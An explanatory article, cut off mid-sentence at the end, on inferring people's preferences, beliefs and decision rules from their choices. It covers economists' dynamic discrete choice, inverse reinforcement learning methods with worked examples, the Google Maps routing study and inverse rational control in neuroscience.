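# Inferring people's decision rules from their behaviour, and judging their rationality by them

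## What has to be inferred from behaviour, and why is it hard?

Inferring decision rules from behaviour means working back from what people do to the goals, beliefs and ways of choosing that led them to do it. Economists, psychologists, control engineers and computer scientists all study this problem, mostly under different names. An observer can record that a commuter took the bus or that a mechanic replaced an engine, but cannot directly measure how much the commuter values ten more minutes of sleep or how likely the mechanic thought a breakdown was, and so has to infer these from the choices. Philosophers are also interested in the problem, because whether someone acted rationally usually depends on what that person wanted and believed.

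A *decision rule* is a mapping from the situation a person is in to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy. "Take an umbrella whenever the sky is grey" is a decision rule, and an observer who watched for long enough could write it down without any theory of why the person follows it. Explaining why takes four more concepts. *Reward* is a number for how much the person values an outcome; economists writing about single choices usually say *utility*. A *belief* is the probability the person gives to something. The *internal model* is the person's beliefs about how the world works, including how their own actions change it and how reliable their observations are. The *planner* is whatever turns rewards and beliefs into actions, including its limits and biases. Two chess players may want to win equally badly and know the rules equally well, but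 still move differently because one looks further ahead.

The textbook planner maximises *expected utility*. For each available action, the person multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The person then takes the action with the highest total.

### An umbrella on a mostly dry day

Suppose that carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 5. Someone who carries the umbrella stays dry but always has 1 unit of annoyance. Someone who leaves it at home has 5 units if it rains, so their expected annoyance is 5 times the chance of rain. The two choices are equally good when the chance of rain is 20%, and carrying the umbrella is better when the chance is higher.

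An observer who knows that the true chance of rain is 10% sees a woman walking to the station with an umbrella. By the observer's figures, she has accepted a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. She may mind getting wet more than the observer supposed, perhaps because she has an interview. If getting wet would be a loss of more than 10 to her, carrying the umbrella is the better choice even at a 10% chance. Or she may mind the wet exactly as much as the observer supposed but believe the chance of rain is above 20%. Or she may not have weighed anything, and picked up the umbrella from habit or by mistake.

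The act is the same in every case, and more than one of the explanations can be true at once. If *p* is her probability of rain and *L* is her loss from getting wet, carrying the umbrella is optimal whenever *p* × *L* is greater than 1, so a belief of 15% and a loss of 7 explain her choice as well as either extreme does. From one observed choice, the observer gets one inequality with two unknowns, and only by assuming that she was optimising.

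To allow for slips, researchers commonly use *softmax* choice, also called Boltzmann or logit choice. The person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a noise parameter. When the noise is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. With a noise parameter of 0.5 and the original costs, a person who correctly believes in the 10% chance still carries the umbrella on about 27% of such mornings.

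Watching her for a month would therefore help to identify slips, since an occasional error looks different from a daily practice. But if every morning were alike, it would do little to separate a strong dislike of rain from an overestimate of its chance. For that, the observer needs to see different kinds of mornings or choices. Given a 10% forecast that she fully trusts, the woman who had overestimated the rain would leave the umbrella at home, while the woman with the interview would still take it. The observer could also offer each of them a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The one who believes the chance is 25% should pay up to 25p for it and the other no more than 10p, provided that money is worth the same to them wet or dry. A woman who carries the umbrella out of habit might take it even through a fortnight of guaranteed sunshine.

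Economists often avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that a person's beliefs equal the true probabilities. Her belief is then 10% by assumption, and if she is optimising, her loss from getting wet must exceed 10. If her loss is actually 5 and her belief is mistaken, the estimated loss will be more than twice the true one, and the data will not show the error.

### Choices in sequence, and under uncertainty

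Most choices also alter what a person can do next. The standard description is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a transition probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s*′. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person cares about later rewards. The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the most that the person can expect from there onwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

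V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The optimal decision rule picks the action that attains the maximum in every state.

The best-known real case is Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how he decided when to replace a bus's engine. In Iskhakov's description, each bus came into the shop once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. The main state variable is mileage. Replacement is expensive this month but saves money over the following years, so an observer who looked only at immediate rewards would have to conclude that Zurcher valued buying engines for its own sake. When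 future costs are included, the optimal rule is simply to replace the engine once the mileage reaches a fixed cutoff.

Real records do not fit a cutoff so neatly. In *Lecture notes*, Shum discusses Rust's study of 62 buses and points out that if the observer sees everything Zurcher saw, the model cannot explain why he might replace one engine at 20,000 miles but not another at the same mileage. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also responded to things missing from the data, such as a strange noise. Under a particular assumption about how these unseen factors vary, the probability of each choice takes exactly the softmax form.

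So the same formula can have different meanings. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the economic and machine-learning methods in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that in the economists' models each person chooses optimally and only appears random to an outsider who lacks some of the information. In machine learning, the randomness comes from a term in the objective that favours varied behaviour. A psychologist may read the formula as a record of mistakes. The fitted noise parameter can't show whether Zurcher erred or had reasons that the researcher couldn't see.

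The person may not see the state either. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process the person receives only uncertain signals, and keeps a belief *b*(*s*), a probability for every state. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum, now over the previous states, gives the probability of each new state before the signal arrives. The first factor weights that probability by how likely the signal would be in that state, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The person plans as before, but uses the belief in place of the state.

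In the umbrella example, suppose that rain falls on 10% of days, and that dark morning clouds appear on 80% of the days when it later rains and 30% of the days that stay dry. Someone who sees dark clouds should raise the probability of rain from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%, which is just enough to justify taking the umbrella. A neighbour who thinks that dark clouds appear on 60% of dry days arrives at about 13% and leaves the umbrella behind. Both dislike rain equally, started from the same 10% and saw the same clouds. They differ only in the part of their internal model that describes how reliably clouds predict rain. An observer who didn't see the clouds would see two people acting differently on a day with a 10% chance of rain, and might well attribute the difference to their preferences.

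### Why anyone wants the hidden parts

A decision rule copied from the data is enough to predict a person's behaviour as long as conditions stay the same. Rawat and Rust use Danish car taxes to show how copying fails when conditions change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so past purchases contain almost no examples of what Danes would do under a lower tax, and a rule copied from them could not predict it. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated consumers' preferences from how people bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed how people with the same preferences would behave under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel made most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

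Machine learning researchers have a similar motive. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a compact statement of what someone is after. A second agent can use it even in a somewhat different setting, such as one with additional states. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, with 360 million parameters, and used them to recommend routes. The reported gain in route quality was 16 to 24%. But these advantages depend on recovering the right reward. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards which fit the observed behaviour equally well can give different predictions once the environment changes, which is when the predictions are needed.

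Helping a person also requires telling her beliefs from her preferences. The woman who overestimates the rain needs a better forecast. The one who hates getting wet wouldn't benefit from the forecast, but might like a lighter umbrella. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, formally models this problem as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is and has to learn what the person wants in order to help.

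People who want an explanation disagree about how literally to take the hidden parts. The economist Paul Samuelson remarked in his Nobel lecture that a ball rolls down a slope "as if to minimize the integral of action", a description physicists find useful although nobody attributes a goal to the ball. On this view, a utility function is a convenient summary of regularities in choice. According to Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted more than a summary. He was after partial belief as something in the person that helps to cause their actions. The as-if reading may be good enough for forecasting car sales, but it is much harder to accept for anyone who proposes to correct a person's beliefs, since there must then be beliefs to correct.

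Judging the rationality of the woman with the umbrella also requires the literal reading. If she has a loss of 12 and a correct belief, she has made no mistake. If she believes in a 25% chance, she has chosen well given that belief, and any criticism applies to the belief itself. She may have ignored the forecast, or the forecaster may have misprinted it, and philosophers disagree about whether to judge her by her beliefs, her evidence or the facts. If she took the umbrella by a slip, she failed even by her own standards. A habit is harder to judge, because never checking the forecast saves her a little trouble every morning, which may be worth occasionally carrying an umbrella she doesn't need.

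### A short history

Researchers have tried to measure what lies behind choices for about a century. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published after his death, argued that the odds a person will accept on bets measure their degrees of belief, and gave axioms for preference from which the laws of probability follow. In 1938 Samuelson complained that economists had officially given up utility while their analysis still showed "vestigial traces" of it. He proposed to work from choices and, as Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes it, aimed to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. The statistician Leonard Savage combined the two approaches in 1954. As Zappia puts it in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, he argued that people should behave "as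 though their beliefs were personal, subjective probabilities". Engineers came to the question through control theory. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) published on an inverse problem in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, then asked which performance criteria would make a given control law optimal, and answered the question for a restricted class of linear systems. A year later Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied Kalman's question to human operators. They noted that a suitable choice of loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one, and they called their own data inconclusive. In 1987 Rust's study of Zurcher applied the inverse problem to sequential economic choices. Computer scientists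 call their version inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They found, as Obermayer and Muckler had, that far too many candidates fit, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal.

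## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover what someone wants?

In the simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the person's entire decision rule, assumes that the rule is optimal, and has to infer only the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first worked out exactly which rewards would make a given rule optimal.

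Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P the table of transition probabilities when the person follows her rule, and Pₐ the table when she takes some other action *a*. If she follows the rule for ever, the values of the states are (I − βP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Her rule is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every alternative *a*,

(P − Pₐ)(I − βP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

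If a person chooses optimally, her action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any alternative would. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the Bellman equation. The reward for the present state is the same whatever she does, so it cancels, leaving only a comparison of where each action leads.

Suppose a retired man can spend each day at home or in the park, and he always goes to the park. For him, the condition is that the reward for the park must be at least as high as the reward for home. Rewards of 1 for the park and 0 for home pass, and so do 100 and 99. So do 0 and 0, because every decision rule is optimal if nothing matters to him. For the same reason, a reward of zero everywhere passes for any behaviour. Watching him for longer won't rule out any of these rewards, since the observer already knows his whole decision rule. Cao, Cohen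 and Szpruch point out more generally that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Researchers therefore need a further principle for choosing among the rewards that pass, and they have proposed several.

### Margins, feature counts and priors

Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the observed action beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the researcher has to cap the size of the rewards. With a cap of 1 in either direction, the method assigns the man in the park a reward of 1 for the park and −1 for home, which is the strongest preference the cap allows. His behaviour doesn't show that his preference is strong, because he would act the same way if he liked the park only very slightly more than home.

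Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea in 2006 by requiring a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from what the person did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these methods perform poorly when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. This is usually the case with real people, who make mistakes and care about things the researcher left out of the model.

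*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a way to perform about as well as an expert without knowing the expert's reward. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the minutes, tolls and left turns in a drive. The expected reward of a decision rule is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, or *feature counts*, so two rules with equal feature counts earn equal expected rewards, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's average minutes, tolls and left turns therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards. The paper shows that its algorithm gets close to the expert's performance in a small number of iterations, though it may never recover the expert's reward.

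Matching the expert's counts may be enough for a robot, but it doesn't show what the expert wanted. It also doesn't determine how the learner should behave, because very different rules can produce the same counts. For example, a driver who takes a 20-minute route every day has the same average travel time as one who alternates between 10-minute and 30-minute routes.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treated the reward as an unknown quantity to estimate by Bayes' rule. The researcher starts with a prior probability for each possible reward *r*, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that reward:

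P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) × Π [ exp(Q*(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q*(s, a′)/σ) ]

The product runs over the observed choices and the sum over the actions available each time. *Q\**(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* now and choosing optimally ever after, and σ is the noise parameter. The fraction is the softmax formula, so an occasional slip lowers the probability of a reward without ruling it out. The result is a range of plausible rewards rather than a single answer, which better reflects what the observer knows. When the choices fit several rewards equally well, the prior determines which is more probable. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward under one particular prior, which favours rewards of zero in most states. Anyone who uses the method is therefore assuming that such rewards are more likely.

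### Maximum entropy and the soft Bellman equation

Ziebart and colleagues found a flaw in the softmax formula above. When choices come in sequence, it can give different probabilities to routes with the same total reward. Suppose a driver at A can take the main road straight to B, at a reward of −2. Or she can take a side road to a junction C, at −1, and then either of two streets to B, at −1 each. All three routes have a total reward of −2, so she is indifferent between them. With σ = 1 and no discounting, the formula gives the main road 50% and each route through C 25%, because it first splits the probability equally between the main road and the side road. On the way back, she chooses among all three routes at B, and each gets a third.

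The alternative comes from a principle of the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Of all the probability distributions that agree with the data, he recommended the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no assumptions beyond the data. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to Abbeel and Ng's condition. Of the distributions over routes that match the observed feature counts, they chose the one with the highest entropy. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so routes with equal rewards are equally probable.

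The 2008 version works best where actions have certain results, as turns at a junction do. Where chance plays a part, the entropy of whole paths also includes the randomness of the world, and Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the model towards risky actions. In 2010 Ziebart and others replaced it with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices:

H = E[ −Σ βᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

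Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Maximising H while matching the feature counts leads to three equations:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The first is softmax again. The other two make up the *soft Bellman equation*, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. As σ approaches zero, the soft equation becomes the ordinary one.

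In the road example, the value at B is 0. The value at C is log(2e⁻¹), or about −0.31, which is higher than the −1 for either street alone because drivers can choose between two. The side road therefore has a value of −1.31, compared with −2 for the main road, and two thirds of drivers take it. They split evenly between the two streets, so each of the three routes gets a third of the drivers. The earlier prediction of 50% for the main road may have been better if the two streets run side by side and drivers hardly distinguish them.

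What remains is to find the weights on the features. Researchers choose the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and the slope of the log-likelihood has a very simple form:

gradient = observed feature counts − predicted feature counts

If the drivers in the data spent more time on motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The process stops when the predicted counts match the observed ones, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights.

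Each iteration begins with a backward pass, in which the computer starts from the destination and solves the soft Bellman equation under the current weights, as in the step from B to C to A above. In the forward pass, it sends imaginary trips out from the origin according to the resulting probabilities and adds up the features along them. It then moves each weight a small distance along the gradient.

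### What ten minutes are worth

Consider a toll road that is 10 minutes faster than the free road. Drivers take it on 70% of trips when the toll is 2 dollars and on 50% when it is 4 dollars. Let *m* be the weight on a minute saved and *c* the weight on a dollar kept. Under softmax with σ = 1, the logarithm of the odds of taking the toll road equals the difference in reward between the two roads:

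10m − 2c = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

10m − 4c = log(0.5/0.5) = 0

Subtracting the second from the first gives *c* ≈ 0.42, and then *m* ≈ 0.17. A minute is worth 0.17/0.42, or 40 cents, so an hour is worth 24 dollars.

The iterative method reaches the same answer less directly. Suppose the record contains equal numbers of trips at each toll, and drivers saved 6 minutes and paid $1.70 on an average trip. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that drivers pay on 50% of trips at either toll, which gives averages of 5 minutes and $1.50. The gradient is therefore 1 for minutes saved and 0.20 for dollars paid, and with a step size of 0.01 the weights become 0.01 and 0.002. The weight on dollars now has the wrong sign, making paying mildly attractive, because drivers paid more than the 50% prediction implied. The predicted share rises to about 53% at both tolls, and the step is repeated. Once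 the share passes roughly 57%, predicted spending exceeds $1.70 and the weight on dollars starts to fall. The predicted averages match the observed ones only when the predicted shares are 70% and 50%, and by then the weights are 0.17 and −0.42.

Only the ratio of these weights is meaningful on its own, because drivers who cared twice as much about both time and money, but were also twice as noisy, would produce the same percentages. The percentages would also be the same if each driver always chose the same way but some would pay more than others to save ten minutes.

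### Harold Zurcher's unseen reasons

Economists had arrived at the same formulas about twenty years earlier. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher and his bus engines is an example of what they call *dynamic discrete choice*. Rust represented the circumstances that only Zurcher could see as a term ε(*a*) added to the value of each action. In the model, Zurcher always takes the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ε(*a*).

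This becomes softmax if we assume that the unseen terms follow a bell-like distribution called the extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution and are drawn afresh every month. The expected value of the best action, before Zurcher learns this month's unseen terms, is then σ log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ), as in the soft Bellman equation. In maximum entropy methods the extra value comes from a direct preference for varied behaviour, while in Rust's model it is Zurcher's benefit from being able to respond to what he sees. Rawat and Rust say it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and the economists' reading is more plausible for a mechanic like Zurcher.

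The two readings fit the data equally well but lead to different advice. Suppose that at a certain mileage keeping the engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it, with σ = 1. Zurcher will still replace it in about 12% of months at that mileage. Forbidding those replacements would save the company money if they are mistakes, which is how Ramachandran and Amir's method treats departures from the best action, but would lose it money if he makes them because he has heard something wrong with the engine.

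Rust's reading assumes that, given the mileage, the unseen terms are independent from one month to the next. But a strange noise in March will probably still be there in April. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that economists make it mainly to keep the computation manageable.

Rust's method still takes a lot of computation, because an outer loop tries different costs and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each one. Hotz and Miller (1993) reduced this work by using the fact that the log odds of two actions give the difference in their values, so a researcher can estimate that difference from how often each action was chosen. If the reward is linear in its features, most of the computation then has to be done only once, though the estimated frequencies add some error. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) extended this with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement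 learning technique that estimates values directly from observed transitions, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the transition probabilities.

### Why a learned reward may not travel

Adversarial methods also work without the transition probabilities, and they can handle problems with too many states to list. In Ho and Ermon's 2016 version, a neural network called the discriminator is trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from a learner's. The learner is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its pairs for the expert's. When training succeeds, the learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

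It is tempting to treat the discriminator's output as the expert's reward. But the best possible discriminator computes

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / [ d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a) ]

where *d*_E and *d*_π are how often the expert and the learner are in state *s* taking action *a*, with later visits discounted. How often someone is somewhere depends on how the world works as well as on what they want. Suppose that commuters drive down Mill Lane because it leads to the only bridge. A learner that avoids Mill Lane is easy to tell from a commuter, so the discriminator rewards being on Mill Lane. If the bridge closes, that reward still sends the learner down Mill Lane, while the commuters, who only ever wanted to get to work, go another way.

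Fu and colleagues (2018) used a simulated four-legged robot to demonstrate the problem. According to Rawat and Rust, a robot trained by Ho and Ermon's method failed completely after the experimenters disabled two of its legs. Fu and colleagues had split the discriminator into one part for the reward and another for how promising each state is. They kept only the first part, and with that reward the robot learned to crawl on its remaining legs. Their proof that the split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, assumes that the result of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state. The second assumption fails when the reward includes a toll for choosing a road or the cost of replacing an engine, because both depend on the action taken.

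More recent work replaces those conditions with facts about the setting. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people reading fiction sold in instalments. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set the value of stopping to zero. With that value fixed, they can separate the pleasure of the present chapter from the hope of better ones later. Their estimates suggest that making weaker chapters free for readers who are willing to pay can increase those readers' later purchases. The separation is only as reliable as the assumption that stopping is worth zero, which could be wrong for someone who quits one serial to start another.

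### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum entropy method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks and divided it into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted one set of weights for all the drivers. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and end of each trip.

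On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Rawat and Rust describe this as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly, but 53% of trips matched on at least 90% of their distance. Predicting the fastest route at typical speeds gave 72.4% and 43% on the same measures. The margin method reached 75.3% and 47%, and a softmax model of the kind Ramachandran and Amir used reached 77.7% and 51% at its best. So most of the model's accuracy comes from drivers liking to save time, and the fitted preferences improved on that by about six percentage points of distance. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also inferred a driver's next turn and likely destination from the part of the route already driven.

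*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a study several orders of magnitude larger, using a network of 200 million states and trips from a two-week period. The "16 to 24%" improvement in route quality is the relative increase in the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the driven one, compared with a hand-tuned system that starts from travel time and adds penalties for things like U-turns. Exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide, a 16% gain, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the trial cities, a 24% gain.

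In the same study, Barnes and colleagues compared the main algorithms. They showed that three of them differ in how many steps of random choice the model allows for before it assumes the person takes the best route. Maximum margin allows for none, the Bayesian method allows for one, and maximum entropy allows for random choices all the way to the destination. They then tried intermediate numbers of steps. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for driving in nine trial cities, where predicting the fastest route gave 40.3%.

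| Method | Simple linear reward | Best reward model tried |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 48.5 |
| Bayesian | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Adjustable horizon | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The last three methods performed about equally well. The new method's lead over its nearest rival was about 0.2 percentage points for both cars and two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122, which most researchers would not call significant. With a horizon of ten steps, it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may consider all routes within some distance and only approximate beyond it, but such a small difference in performance is weak evidence of how drivers think.

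A richer reward helps much more, adding about five points to each of the last three rows. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters belong to a model that gives every stretch of road its own reward. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers went through it, and the model fitted a large positive reward to that stretch because the reward was the only part that could change to make up for the map's error. This correction is useful for recommending routes, but the reward is false as a measure of what drivers want. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges that some of the learned rewards will not reflect people's true preferences. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so part of the match may come from drivers following the app's directions.

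### When drivers are wrong about the road

A mistake by the drivers would end up in the inferred reward just as the mapmakers' mistake about the gate did. Most of the methods above assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs are correct. The Pittsburgh model, for example, assumes that the cabbies know the roads. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that do without transition probabilities also make this assumption, because they use what happened next in place of what the person expected.

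In the toll example, the estimate of 24 dollars an hour assumes that drivers know the toll road saves 10 minutes. Suppose they all think it saves 15. They are then indifferent between paying 4 dollars and driving for 15 more minutes, so they value an hour at 16 dollars. This fits the observed choices equally well, with 70% taking the toll road at 2 dollars and 50% at 4 dollars. If the road authority then put up a sign with the true saving, the share taking the toll road at 4 dollars would fall from 50% to about 36%. An analyst who had assumed correct beliefs would have predicted no change.

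## How can a person's beliefs about the world be recovered from their actions?

The analyst could have avoided this mistake by estimating the drivers' beliefs along with the value of their time. Neuroscientists have developed a general method for this, called *inverse rational control*, mostly to study animals that seem to perform badly in experiments. A monkey that keeps missing its target may be careless, but it may also be doing the right thing for a world slightly different from the one the experimenters built. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, described it in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. His group simulates many agents, each following the best decision rule for a different world, and gives them all the task that the animal faced. The group then looks for the agent whose behaviour most closely matches the animal's.

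### From actions to assumptions

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes the task as a partially observable Markov decision process with two sets of parameters. The experimenter chose the true parameters, φ, and so knows them. The agent's own parameters, θ, describe how it thinks the world changes, how reliable it thinks its observations are, and how much it values each outcome or dislikes each effort. The method assumes that the agent understands the structure of the task, for example that food comes and goes at some rate, but allows it to be wrong about the numbers.

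For each candidate θ, the computer finds the best decision rule for an agent with those assumptions by solving the Bellman equation with beliefs in place of states. Wu and colleagues use a softmax rule with a small noise parameter, partly to give the computer a slope to follow towards a better θ. If an agent always took the best action, most small changes in θ would leave its behaviour unchanged, and others would switch it suddenly.

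The researcher next reconstructs the agent's beliefs. Knowing what the agent saw, the researcher can apply Bayes' rule under θ, one observation at a time, to find what an agent with those assumptions would have believed at each moment. The faster an agent thinks food returns, the sooner it should expect to find some in a box it has emptied, and the sooner it should go back. Neuroscientists also want to look for these reconstructed beliefs in brain activity, which is the aim of *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020).

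Finally, the researcher checks how well each θ explains the actions. If θ and the observations determine the beliefs exactly, the log-likelihood is

log L(θ) = Σ log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)

where *b*ₜ is the reconstructed belief at time *t* and π is the best rule under θ. The computer adjusts θ in small steps, as it does the feature weights in maximum entropy methods. In Wu and colleagues' version the beliefs also vary slightly at random, so the computer alternates between estimating the beliefs under the current θ and improving θ given those beliefs. Every round raises the likelihood, but the process can stop at a θ that is merely better than its neighbours.

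### A forager with two boxes

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager that can stand at either of two boxes or rest between them. Food appears in each box and vanishes from it at random, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The forager gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and loses 0.3 for pressing the button that opens a box and 0.2 for each step of travel.

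In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and vanished with a probability of 0.05. The forager assumed 0.20 and 0.10. These errors affect when it opens the box again. Just after a press, it knows the box is empty. Ignoring the colours, the true chance of food is then 15% after one step, 27% after two and 37% after three, but the forager believes it is 20%, 34% and 44%. If it considered only the next press, it would open the box as soon as the chance exceeded 30%, since pressing reduces its reward by 0.3. It would therefore press after two steps, when it should wait for three.

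An observer who assumed the forager's beliefs were correct could explain the early press by a lower cost, because a forager with correct beliefs and a cost of 0.25 would also press after two steps. Looking at the second box wouldn't help, because both foragers would press after three steps with the rates that Wu and colleagues used there. The colours are more useful because the forager thought they were more reliable than they were, so it would react to them more strongly than an agent with correct beliefs. A lower cost of pressing would not have that effect.

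The method recovered the forager's parameters approximately from 5,000 time steps. The fitted forager expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original did, but its higher cost of pressing offset the effect on its behaviour. When Wu and colleagues simulated a forager with the fitted values, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and left similar gaps between presses. The method can therefore predict behaviour without recovering the parameters exactly, but these statistics hardly distinguish between two somewhat different combinations of beliefs and costs.

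### When the observer can't see what the agent sees

In the two-box task, the researcher sees the same colours as the forager, but an observer usually has less information than the person being observed. For example, someone crossing a dark room has a rough sense of how far they have walked, which nobody else can measure directly. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to such private observations and to continuous movement.

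Their simulated agent has to catch fireflies in a virtual world. A firefly blinks briefly somewhere on the ground, and the agent earns a reward if it steers there and stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the agent must estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. An agent that underestimates its speed will also underestimate how far it has travelled, and will go past the firefly.

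Solving such a task afresh for every candidate θ would take far too long. Kwon and colleagues instead trained a pair of neural networks on many randomly chosen values of θ, with θ as one of the inputs, so that the trained networks give a nearly optimal rule for any θ in the range. To deal with the private observations, the computer generates 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have had, and works out the beliefs that each would have produced. It then looks for the θ that gives the highest average value of

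Σ [ log P(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) ]

The first term is high when the imagined observations are plausible for an agent with those senses, and the second is high when the resulting beliefs explain its actions. The true rules of the world can be left out of the calculation, because the agent's assumptions do not affect how the world responds to a given action.

The estimates came close to the true values with 500 simulated fireflies, each taking about 5 to 15 time steps. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, found that the true values almost always lay within the 95% confidence intervals. Kwon and colleagues did not compare their method with any other because none existed for problems of this kind. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the machine-learning conference's summary of its referees' opinions, praised the paper but named the experiments as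 its one important weakness. The simulations show that the method can recover the beliefs of an agent that plans well given what it believes, but not whether monkeys or people are such agents.

Kwon and colleagues call such an agent "rational but not optimal". It is rational in the sense that it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to its own model of the world, but it earns less reward than it could because that model is wrong. The forager that opens the box one step too early is an example. This technical use of "rational" doesn't settle the philosophers' dispute about false beliefs.

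The method assumes that the animal is rational and does not test whether it is. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that the best-fitting agent is rational by construction, and that fitting the model to a real animal would not prove that the animal belongs to the family of agents considered. The method would assign even a careless monkey the beliefs that came closest to making sense of its carelessness. To guard against this, researchers have to test the fitted beliefs on new data or compare them with explanations of a different kind.

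### Misunderstood controls

False beliefs are easier to study when the person can see the state of the world perfectly well but misunderstands how their own actions change it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) worked on this case in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*

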